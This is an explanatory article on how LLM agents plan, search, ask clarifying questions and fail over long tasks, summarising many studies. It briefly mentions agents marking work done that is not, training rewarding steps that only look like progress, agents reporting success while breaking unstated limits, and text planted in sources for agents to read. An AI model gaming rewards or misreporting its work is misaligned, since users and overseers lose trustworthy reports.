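*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), a study described by Chen and colleagues, compared two versions of an agent that had the same tools, examples and models. One chose a single tool call at a time. The other wrote out every call before making any, and wrote a new plan only if a call failed. Planning in full was as accurate as planning step by step and used between a third and half as many tokens.

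The planning agent and the step-by-step agent can use the same information, but at different times. If step four fails, the planning agent writes a new plan using the first four calls and their results, which the step-by-step agent would also have. Many earlier studies didn't let the planning agent revise its plan, which may be why planning first seemed fragile.

The roughly 3,000 test questions required several lookups each, such as "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?" Most were about structured databases and the rest were about Wikipedia. The researchers compared the planning agent with the step-by-step agent using four models on five groups of questions, which gives 20 comparisons. The planning agent was more accurate in 11 and the step-by-step agent in nine, and the difference in accuracy was under three percentage points in 15 of the 20.

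Accuracy was roughly equal overall, but there were large exceptions in both directions. Gemini-3-Flash was about 15 and 17 points less accurate on two of the database sets when it worked step by step, while Qwen3-235B was nearly 10 points more accurate that way on the Wikipedia questions. The overall result therefore doesn't reliably predict how a particular model will do.

Step-by-step planning used between 1.3 and 4.7 times as many input tokens as full plans, because the model has to reread the tool descriptions and the growing record before every call. The gap was widest with 27 tools and much smaller with two. Full plans reduced output tokens for GPT-5-mini but increased them for the other three models, including Gemini-3-Flash, although the paper's text reports a saving for that model. Providers often charge less for input they have recently processed, so full plans may save less money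 than the token counts suggest.

The study also found these loops in newer models. On the Wikipedia questions, Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical tool call in 45.5% of cases when it worked step by step and 5.9% when it planned ahead. GPT-5-mini did so in 39.5% and 6.3% of cases. The other two models rarely repeated calls with either method. Otani and colleagues suspect that writing a complete new plan makes the model reconsider its strategy, while choosing only the next call makes it easy to repeat an earlier one.

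All the tasks were questions with definite answers in sources that didn't change. The agents never booked, bought or deleted anything, and didn't have to explore an unfamiliar system or react to new events. The researchers say that step-by-step planning may be better for exploratory or fast-changing tasks. They also studied only sequences of tool calls, not how an agent should divide a large project.

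Another limit is that the agent replanned only when a call returned no valid result, which is easy to detect. In the dinner example, a search that finds the wrong Ana still returns a valid message, so the agent would continue with its plan. Working step by step at least gives the model a chance to catch the mistake.

An agent can also explore several plans at once, which takes more computation. In Tree of Thoughts, the model writes several partial solutions, evaluates them, continues with the promising ones and goes back if they fail. Only nine of the 182 planning papers in the survey by Chen and colleagues fall into this category. Searching through possible reasoning takes only computing time, but an agent can't always test real actions this way. For example, it can't send the guests three different invitations to see which works best.

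### How current agents keep track

Claude Code and Codex both run an interleaved loop, and their developers have added a way for the model to plan within it. According to Otani and colleagues, coding agents increasingly divide a task at the start and make several tool calls in a batch. Researchers still know little about when an agent should switch between dividing the task at the start and planning step by step.

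Both products have offered the model a to-do list tool whose items are marked pending, in progress or completed. The tool only records the list, so in ReAct's terms, a call to it is a thought with a fixed format. For the dinner, the list might start with Ana's allergy and end with the message to the guests. If the best restaurant had no table before nine, the model could add "ask whether nine is too late" or cross out that restaurant.

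The list also puts the remaining work back into the most recent part of the context. Chen and colleagues report that models use information less reliably when it is far from either end of a long context, so this may help on long tasks. Unlike BabyAGI's prioritiser, the model can delete tasks, and it has the results available when it edits the list. But the model also decides when to tick off an item, so a completed list doesn't prove that the work is done.

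In a plan mode, the model can read and search but cannot change anything until it has presented a plan, usually for the user to approve. This avoids the weakness of Plan-and-Solve, because the model can gather facts before it writes the plan. For example, a dinner plan could name a restaurant that has a free table at 7:30. Once work begins, the agent returns to the ordinary loop and can depart from the plan if the table has been taken.

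Agents on long jobs also keep notes in files. Claude Code and Codex start by reading files of standing instructions (usually named CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md), and the model can also record what it has finished and what it should do next. AutoGPT already had a folder for files in 2023. Because a file exists outside the context window, a later session can use it to continue the work. Mistakes can carry over too. If the agent writes "Ana: no dairy" after reading the wrong message, the next session will start with the wrong allergy.

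When the context window fills up and a summary replaces the record, the summary can cause errors too. According to research covered by Chen and colleagues, general-purpose summaries tend to drop details that a later step needs. For example, a summary might keep "found a restaurant that suits Ana" but lose "peanuts". If the restaurant then cancels, the agent is in the same position as BabyAGI, with the name of a finished task but not its result.

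Researchers have tried more selective methods. Context-Folding removes the detailed record of a sub-task only after the agent has completed it. Git Context Controller manages the context much as programmers manage versions of their code, with saved points and branches. ACON compresses the context according to what later steps are likely to need.

### From the prompt into the model

In 2022 and 2023, most of the planning method was in the prompt. ReAct relied on worked examples, Plan-and-Solve on an extra sentence, and BabyAGI on three sets of instructions. A current coding agent usually divides a task into sub-tasks without any of these, because training has made this behaviour more likely.

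The ReAct experiments gave an early sign that training could teach a model to turn a goal into sub-tasks. With smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods. After the researchers trained these models on 3,000 runs that had reached the right answer, ReAct became the best of the four. The smallest trained model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did better with ReAct than a model nearly eight times its size did with any of the prompting methods.

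That training taught the models to imitate successful runs, whereas reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts. Developers give it a task with a result they can check, such as a program that must pass a set of tests, and let it try many times. The training software scores the attempts and adjusts the model so that the choices in the better ones become more likely. If attempts that begin with a plan or change course after an error succeed more often, the model will plan and change course more often, even though nobody has written a plan for it to copy. This way of training models to reason became widely known with OpenAI's o1 (2024), and developers have since applied it to tool use.

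Erdogan and colleagues compared their system, Plan-and-Act, with WebRL, a single model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. WebRL completed 49.1% of the WebArena-Lite tasks without a separate planner. Plan-and-Act's executor, which had learned by imitation, completed 37.0% alone and 43.6% with the best planner that didn't revise its plans. It beat WebRL only when the planner revised the plan after every action. The comparison isn't clean, since the systems started from different versions of Meta's Llama model. Plan-and-Act also depended partly on reinforcement learning, because the team used WebRL to produce the successful runs from which it made its training plans.

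Long tasks are harder to train on because a single score at the end gives little information. An agent might make forty tool calls and send the group to a restaurant that uses a lot of peanuts because the second call found a message from the wrong Ana. The failing score doesn't show which call was the mistake, so training may also discourage the thirty-nine reasonable choices.

Developers increasingly score individual steps as well as the outcome, as Chen and colleagues describe. A person or another model then has to judge what counts as progress. If researchers use the same assumptions to train an agent and to evaluate it, the agent can score well for steps that only look like progress.

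## How does an agent produce and answer its own questions?

An agent working on the dinner request has to deal with questions the user never raised. Its model's training may already cover whether satay sauce contains peanuts. That training won't include Ana's allergies, so the agent has to search the user's messages for them. The user should decide whether nine o'clock is too late for dinner.

Unlike the slot questions of an Alexa skill, all three questions arise during the task. Answering them takes a few more words of text, a tool call, or a moment of the user's attention, depending on the question.

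### Questions the model can answer itself

The question "In what year was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?" contains two smaller questions: who wrote the book (John Boyne) and when he was born (1971). Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering the second part requires the answer to the first.

A model may know both facts and still get the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), after testing GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it in newer models. They looked only at cases where a model answered both parts correctly, and counted how often it then failed the combined question:

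```
gap = 1 − (cases with both parts and the combined question right)
          / (cases with both parts right)
```

| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns, and Llama 3 stopped improving somewhere before 405 billion parameters. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, which probably explains much of their advantage. Khandelwal and Pavlick are more careful about o4-mini, since OpenAI hasn't published how it works. The figures also combine only four tasks, including arithmetic, with 100 examples each.

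Small models often answer only the first step of a two-step question. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with one to two billion parameters answered nearly all the single-step questions correctly but only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-step questions, in the first wording tested. A typical mistake was to answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

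One explanation lies in how these models process text through a stack of layers. The lower layers find the intermediate answer and the upper layers use it to look up the second fact, according to work summarised in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026). As models grow, they get better at finding the intermediate answer but hardly better at using it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same weakness. The lower layers may retrieve "John Boyne" correctly, but the upper layers often do not use it.

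More training data doesn't easily fix this. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that put all the facts in the prompt, so the model only had to find that one person was born in the same year as another and then read off the year. At best, models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, chose the correct year from three options about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage over guessing.

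If the model writes down "John Boyne", the name becomes part of the context, and answering "When was John Boyne born?" then requires only one fact. Press and colleagues used this in a prompting method called Self-Ask. Worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to write a follow-up question, answer it, and repeat until it could answer the original. Because each follow-up question stood on its own line, a program could also send it to a search engine.

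*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar method, in which the model lists all the sub-questions before answering any of them. It then answers them in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. For example, if Elsa has five apples and Anna has two more than Elsa, and the problem is to find how many they have together, the first sub-question is how many Anna has. The model answers seven, then uses that to get a total of twelve.

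SCAN is an artificial test in which a model translates commands into actions, so "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. A GPT-3 model got 99.7% of the long commands right with least-to-most prompting, which splits each command into parts before translating it, and 16.2% when it reasoned step by step without splitting the command. But the researchers had written eight examples of how to split commands, so the model was using a method that people had worked out for it.

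These prompts are now mostly of historical interest because reasoning models write intermediate questions without them. But *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) still found that models sometimes answered both sub-questions correctly and got the whole question wrong, at rates of up to 18%. For an agent, the danger is that the model goes straight to an answer without writing down a question it should have asked first.

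### How a model learns to search

When a model doesn't know the answer to a question it has written, it needs a search query. Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to teach models to write these queries.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a question and short instructions to reason whenever new information arrives, search if some knowledge is missing, and answer if nothing more is needed. Suppose the question is when the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born. The model writes some reasoning and then a query, such as "author of The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas", between markers that open and close a search. The harness detects the markers, retrieves three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and inserts them into the context between another pair of markers. The model then continues writing, perhaps with a second query about the author,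 John Boyne. The run ends when the model writes a marked answer or reaches the limit on the number of actions.

The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody scores the queries, so the model learns to write them only from the reward for its final answer. The training objective also subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

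The retrieved Wikipedia passages sit in the same stretch of text as the model's own words, so without a correction, training would also adjust the model as if it had written the passages itself. Jin and colleagues left the passages' tokens out of the calculation that updates the model. Average accuracy was 43.1% with this exclusion and 34.3% without it.

The table compares methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Bamboogle is a set of two-hop questions from Press and colleagues. The average covers Bamboogle and six other question sets.

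| Method | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Retrieve passages once, then answer | 20.8% | 30.4% |
| Search while reasoning, by prompting alone | 29.6% | 20.6% |
| Trained to reason, without search | 29.6% | 27.6% |
| Trained to search (Search-R1) | 43.2% | 43.1% |

A model that was only instructed to search as it went along did worse, on average, than one that retrieved passages once. The benefit seems to come from learning how to search, not just from having a search engine. *ReSearch* (2025) also trained a model to search without showing it any worked examples of reasoning.

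Still, Search-R1 got only 19.6% on MuSiQue, the hardest of the seven sets. The questions in all seven sets also have short factual answers. A reward for exact matches wouldn't work for a restaurant recommendation, where several answers might be good and none has a fixed wording.

### When has the agent searched enough?

Search-R1 has no separate test for whether the agent has found enough evidence, and the reward is the same whether the agent searches once or four times.

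In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward for the final answer only. By the fiftieth training step, it searched in almost every attempt, even when it could have answered from memory. Later in training, nearly half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence.

When each search carried a fixed penalty, the model skipped searches it needed, its accuracy dropped, and training collapsed around step 250. The model also needed to search less as it learned. It could answer 12.7% of the questions without searching at step 100 and 24.3% at step 300.

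Tang and colleagues therefore let the model try each question several times with search and several times without. If it could usually manage without, every search counted against it. If it needed to search, only the excess did:

```
can answer without search:   penalty = α × N
needs search:                penalty = α × max(0, N − N_min)
unclear:                     no penalty
```

N is the number of searches in an attempt, N_min is the fewest in any successful attempt with search, and α sets the size of the penalty. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so the model can't gain by skipping the search and guessing. It starts only after accuracy stops improving, which gives the model time to learn to search properly.

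With Qwen2.5-7B, this system averaged 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question. Search-R1 averaged 42.9% with 1.25 searches in the same comparison. HiPRAG, which scores individual searches, was slightly more accurate at 49.8% but used 2.19 searches per question. The best amount of searching also depends on the question. Pangu DeepDiver, a system covered in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), rewards the model for searching harder when a question is ambiguous.

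Agents also stop searching too soon. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28,493 runs, using a language model to label whether the search results at each point were clear and sufficient. An ordinary Qwen model gave a final answer without having found good evidence in 63.1% of its runs. Agents trained by reinforcement learning did so in 35.3%, but they more often withheld an answer when they had good evidence (8.5% against 3.0%).

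Even with supporting evidence, the trained agents answered correctly only 31.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% without it. These agents all used small models that are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products, but the same two errors are possible in any agent that decides when to stop.

The study also found that after a poor result, rewording the query or following up a lead worked best, while repeating the query barely helped. If an agent searches the messages for "Ana allergy" and finds nothing, it would do better to try "peanuts", "can't eat" or "EpiPen" than to run the same search again.

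### From a request to a report

Deep-research products run the same loop for longer. They take a request, search and read for several minutes or more, and return a report with sources. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that does this along with other everyday work, so the system's stages show how such a product can operate.

Suppose a user asks for a guide to eating out in Lisbon with a peanut allergy. OneDayAgent keeps the original request and writes a brief from it with at most six sub-tasks. One might be to find out which local dishes contain peanuts, and another to find restaurants that publish allergen information. For each sub-task, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls.

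A first query might turn up the menu of a restaurant that fries its food in groundnut oil. The model then generates a follow-up question about whether groundnut oil is the same as peanut oil. It is, so the restaurant may have to come off the list. The brief couldn't have included this question because nobody had read the menu yet.

The harness keeps only snippets of the search results and summarises long pages. When a sub-task ends, the model submits a short answer, and later sub-tasks receive that answer without the full record behind it. The model then combines the answers into a report and checks it against the original request. If something is missing, the agent fixes that part instead of starting again. Some products split the research among several agents working at once.

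On AgentIF-OneDay, a set of 104 tasks from work, study and daily life, OneDayAgent scored 0.821 out of 1 with the model GLM-5.2. OpenAI's Codex scored 0.664 with GPT-5.5 at its medium setting. But OneDayAgent took an average of 54 minutes per task, compared with about five and a half for Codex. OneDayAgent's score also depended heavily on the model, and was between 0.613 and 0.743 with four others.

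A version that didn't divide the task scored 0.771 without the final check and 0.804 with it, and the number of tasks with a score of zero fell from nine to two. But the check led to repairs in only 3.9% of tasks, or about four, which can't account for seven fewer zeros. Chance differences between the runs probably produced some of the gain.

Language models also did the grading, and most of the competing products' scores came from one that was no longer available. Its replacement scored identical work about three points lower, which if anything puts OneDayAgent at a disadvantage. A larger problem is that the tasks include editing files and following procedures, so a high score doesn't show that a system writes accurate research reports.

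### Wrong answers that later questions inherit

An agent that has picked the wrong Ana might next ask, "Which restaurants nearby have dairy-free menus?" The mistake is now built into the question, and a search engine can answer the question without revealing it.

Least-to-most prompting has the same weakness on a small scale. In one test, the model joined the last letters of a list of words by starting with a short list and adding one word at a time. Most of its errors were dropped or extra letters. Since the model builds each answer on the one before, a letter it drops early stays missing.

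Search agents often make unsupported statements in their reasoning. Shao and colleagues checked whether the retrieved evidence backed each reasoning step, and even the best-scoring agent averaged only 27%. Steps that planned the next search scored lowest, under 20% for every agent. An unsupported statement may still be true, so these scores don't measure errors, but they suggest that a guess could easily enter the context and be mistaken for a finding.

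Asking the model to reread its own work isn't a dependable remedy. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning unless the model gets information from outside. In the dinner example, the agent could compare the sender's phone number with the one on Thursday's guest list. It could also keep the source with the answer, as in "Ana Silva, message of 3 March: no peanuts". A note that says only "Ana: peanuts" gives later steps nothing to check. (A source can also be deliberately misleading, if somebody has planted text in it for agents to read.)

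### Asking the user or guessing

If the messages mention two Anas or don't mention an allergy, the agent can guess or ask. Models tend to guess, and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes this to their training, which mainly teaches them to answer questions and not to judge when a request needs clarifying.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much asking questions can help an agent. They took tasks that agents could already do, removed one or two pieces of information, and ran them with and without a tool for asking the user. Another language model played the user. It knew the missing information and answered only questions about it. The table gives the share of tool-use tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

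| Model | One piece missing | One missing, can ask | Two missing | Two missing, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |

All three models scored 100% on the complete tasks because the researchers had kept only tasks the models could solve. Letting the models ask questions recovered much, but not all, of the performance they lost on incomplete tasks. GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models asked too few. Vague wording could be harder to handle than missing information, because a phrase like "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, while a complete gap was sometimes easier to notice.

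Agents asked questions far less often in a larger and more recent experiment. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and the others had a vague or missing goal, context or set of constraints. Five models, including variants of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and met all the constraints in the complete version, including any it had not been given.

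Nobody replied when an agent asked a question. Huang and colleagues instead estimated what a reply would have been worth:

```
estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F
```

C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the complete task, with full instructions. A run in which the agent asked a question gets a score of F.

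| Instructions | Success | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – |
| Vague goal | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Vague context | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Vague constraints | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Even with ideal replies to their questions, agents would have succeeded less than half as often as they did with complete instructions, mainly because they seldom asked. In three of the harnesses, they asked a question in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. Since the same models asked much more often in NullClaw, developers may be able to get agents to ask more often without retraining a model.

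It helped that a missing goal was obvious, because an agent that doesn't know what to produce has a reason to stop and ask. An agent that doesn't know about a spending limit can book a restaurant and report success. With the constraints missing, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but broke a rule every time. The rule-breaking partly reflects the design of the test, since an agent can hardly follow a rule that nobody has mentioned. Still, the result means that users can't count on an agent to ask about limits they forgot to state.

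Telling the model to ask more isn't enough. When Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tried prompting alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. The team trained a model with two rewards instead. One depended on whether the request really was ambiguous, so the model learned when to ask. The other measured how much the user's reply helped:

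```
gain = log p(correct answer, given the reply)
     − log p(correct answer, without the reply)
```

A separate, unchanging model supplies the probabilities p. The reply to "Can you tell me more about Ana?" might barely change them, while the reply to "Can Ana eat peanuts?" could settle the matter. Training this way requires examples already labelled as clear or ambiguous, along with their correct answers. These would be hard to get for something as personal as a dinner.

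A good question still has a cost. Pu and colleagues list the interruption itself, the time the agent spends waiting, and the loss of trust if it asks too much. They suggest that an agent should ask when the expected value of the answer is greater than these costs. In the simplest case, that means asking when

```
chance of a mistake × harm from the mistake > cost of asking
```

The agent may be 95% sure that it has the right Ana, but a 5% chance of an allergic reaction justifies taking ten seconds of the user's time to check. It could be much less sure which of two suitable restaurants the group would prefer and still reasonably choose one without asking.

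An agent can ask the user a better question if it searches first. Suppose it is booking a restaurant table for a group that includes Ana. If it starts by asking "What is Ana allergic to?", the user has to remember. After searching the user's messages, it can ask, "Ana wrote last spring that she can't eat peanuts. Is that right, and is there anything else?" As long as the agent asks before it books the table, the user can correct it in one reply if it has found the wrong Ana, an outdated message or an incomplete list.

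## Why does success become less likely as the chain of steps grows?

If one step of the dinner request goes wrong and nobody notices, the whole job may fail. Longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong, so an agent can be good at each step and still fail at most long tasks.

### The simplest model

Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, regardless of what happened before. Suppose also that every step has to succeed and that nothing repairs a mistake. The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, the chance of getting three right is p × p × p, and for the whole task:

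```
chance of success = p^n
```

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100 = 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Setting p^n to one half gives the length at which success and failure are equally likely:

```
n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)
```

| Steps right | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task | Length with a 50% chance |
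|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes this length about ten times greater. A short test can easily miss the difference. Over ten steps, the success rates of the agents in the last two rows differ by nine percentage points, but over 1,000 steps the one with the higher error rate almost never succeeds.

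A transactional assistant asked to set a timer has to get one action right. It can mishear the request, choose the wrong intent or fill in the wrong slot values, and these errors compound too, but the number of stages is the same for every request. Someone who gives ten commands in a row can also repeat any that fail before going on, so one failure needn't ruin the other nine.

### Three tests of the model

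*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) varied the number of steps directly. Nine models worked on four kinds of artificial task, with 2 to 32 steps, for a total of 10,664 runs. In one kind, the model kept track of account balances through a series of transactions. In another, it followed a hidden chain and had to use a tool at each point to find the next one, so it couldn't plan the route in advance. A program checked every answer.

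For each of the 36 combinations of model and task, Mittal compared three shapes of decline: p^n, a straight line and a sudden drop at some length. The p^n curve fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, the model did almost perfectly up to a certain length and then failed.

Some of the results for the hidden chain look more like that sudden drop:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
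|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

If Qwen2.5-72B followed p^n, its success rate would fall from 87% at eight steps to about 75% at 16, but it fell to 13%. Qwen2.5-7B did better with 16 steps than with four, which p^n can't explain. Every figure is close to a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts behind each, so chance probably accounts for some of the mismatch. Most of the models were also small or old by 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

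Mittal also uses an average per-step reliability of 0.61 to forecast 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks. These forecasts don't follow from the formula, because 0.61^8 is only 0.02. They may be averages of separate forecasts for different models and tasks, some of which hardly ever fail, but the paper doesn't describe them that way.

Wang, Bai and colleagues also found a sudden drop in more realistic tasks (*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, 2026). They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, and collected more than 3,100 runs across the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families. To lengthen a task, they inserted steps that the agent couldn't skip or joined several tasks into one. The success rate usually held steady or fell gradually at first, then fell steeply, whereas a p^n curve loses the most percentage points at the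 start.

The drop in success came after very few added sub-tasks on websites and much later for operating systems and databases. But Wang and colleagues counted combined sub-tasks, and a sub-task can need more actions in one domain than in another, so the points where success dropped can't be compared as numbers of steps.

The largest of the three studies, *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), sorted tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. It tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which gave 23,392 runs after duplicates were removed. The table shows average success in the simpler harness, a ReAct loop.

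| Human working time | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than p^n, but most of their own figures for long tasks show it falling more slowly. They treat a task in the third row as four times as long as one in the first, so the forecast is the short-task success rate to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B, which the paper uses as an example, did worse than its forecast (22.2% against 33.0%), but eight of the ten models did better. Mistral Small, for instance, completed 62.6% against a forecast of about 30%. A forecast based on the actual durations would be even lower, because a 30-minute task is at least six times as long as a five-minute one.

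One study's results mostly fit p^n, another found a sudden drop, and the third found a decline that levelled off. The results probably differ partly because the studies varied different things. Mittal's agents repeated the same kind of step, while Khanal and colleagues compared different tasks, and their longer tasks weren't necessarily harder per step. The results depend heavily on whether errors are independent and every step is equally hard, as the model assumes.

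### When one mistake leads to another

An agent that has picked the wrong Ana will probably search for dairy-free menus next, so its second mistake is much more likely than its first.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for this pattern in runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in applications such as Gmail and Google Calendar. The tasks average about 20 rounds of tool calls, and 22 models attempted each task three times. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs. After an agent called a tool that wasn't on the list, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list too. This figure doesn't measure errors directly, because an unusual tool isn't always a mistake and a reasonable alternative approach can take several calls.

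Lee also compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. The tools chosen in successful and failed runs were hard to tell apart up to the halfway point and differed clearly only from about three-quarters of the way through. In Mittal's experiment, the first error tended to come about a third of the way in. Both findings can be true, because an agent can choose the right tool and then misuse the result. For example, it can correctly search the user's messages and then pick the wrong Ana.

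In Mittal's long runs, agents got 58% of individual steps right in the first third but only 44% in the last third, and they rarely recovered after an error. Some of this fall may come from the way the tasks work. In the bank-account task, one wrong balance can make later balances wrong even if the model does all the remaining sums correctly. In 21% of runs, the model also wrote at least one turn that the harness couldn't parse as a valid action, and this happened more often on longer tasks.

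Khanal and colleagues tried to detect when an agent breaks down by measuring how scattered its choice of tools became over five calls. By this measure, DeepSeek V3, one of the best models in the study, broke down in 19% of runs on the longest tasks, while most of the weaker models never did. The researchers think stronger models attempt more ambitious strategies. But scattered tool use can also be ordinary exploration, and this measure would not detect an agent that repeats the same search forever.

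### Recovery and uneven difficulty

Linked errors make long tasks harder than p^n predicts, while correcting mistakes makes them easier. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand stays wrong. It then succeeds as often as an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right, and the length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced a widely used measure of task length, attributes much of the recent progress on long tasks to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to their mistakes.

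Not every mistake can be repaired, though. An agent can't unsend a message to the guests, for example.

Differences in difficulty can also make the decline look slower than it is for any particular task. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy, and it gets 99.9% of their steps right, while the other half are hard, and it gets 90% right. The agent completes 67% of ten-step tasks. If all the tasks were alike, we would expect it to complete 2% of 100-step tasks (0.67^10). It actually completes 45%, nearly all of them easy ones. The average success rate falls more slowly than p^n, even though each kind of task follows p^n exactly.

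This may explain why success in the study by Khanal and colleagues stopped falling on the longest tasks. On a scale that gives partial credit, the average score for software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the score for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

### Does a long context cause the errors?

A longer task usually produces a longer context, so it is hard to tell which causes the errors. Mittal tried to separate the two by giving models the same operations in three formats. In the ordinary version, each instruction came in its own turn and the whole history stayed in the context. In the compressed version, the harness kept only a summary of the current state and the latest turns. In the third, all the instructions came in a single message.

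Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% in the ordinary version, 50% in the compressed version and 33% in the single message. (These percentages are converted from the slopes in the paper.) Shortening the context made the decline steeper, and Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context.

That conclusion goes a little too far. The compressed version removed earlier work that the model may have needed, so the result is good evidence that cutting the context can do harm, but not that a long context is harmless. To test whether a long context does harm, a researcher would have to add irrelevant text while keeping the steps and the useful information the same.

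Wang and colleagues describe two ways an agent can lose information. Either the harness has dropped or shortened the earlier text, or the text is still in the context but the model doesn't act on it. One shopping agent set a filter for new goods and, after a long series of pages, put a refurbished item in the basket, although the requirement for new goods was still in its context. The researchers used a language model to sort failures into categories like these. It agreed well with a human annotator on 40 failed runs, but two human experts agreed less well with each other, so the boundaries between categories are uncertain.

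Giving the agent a notepad isn't a simple solution either. Khanal and colleagues' second harness let the model save notes and added them to every prompt. None of the ten models scored higher with it on tasks of 30 minutes or more, and Kimi K2.5 fell from 0.85 to 0.71 on the partial-credit scale. The researchers attribute this to the extra calls and the growing number of notes. The notepad was very basic, and a better one might help more.

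### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to measure an agent's time horizon. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of the successful attempts. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%.

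A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human specialists two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The specialists start without any knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer.

The table gives three results from METR's original set of tasks. The 80% figure for GPT-5 comes from a forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

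| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% divided by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

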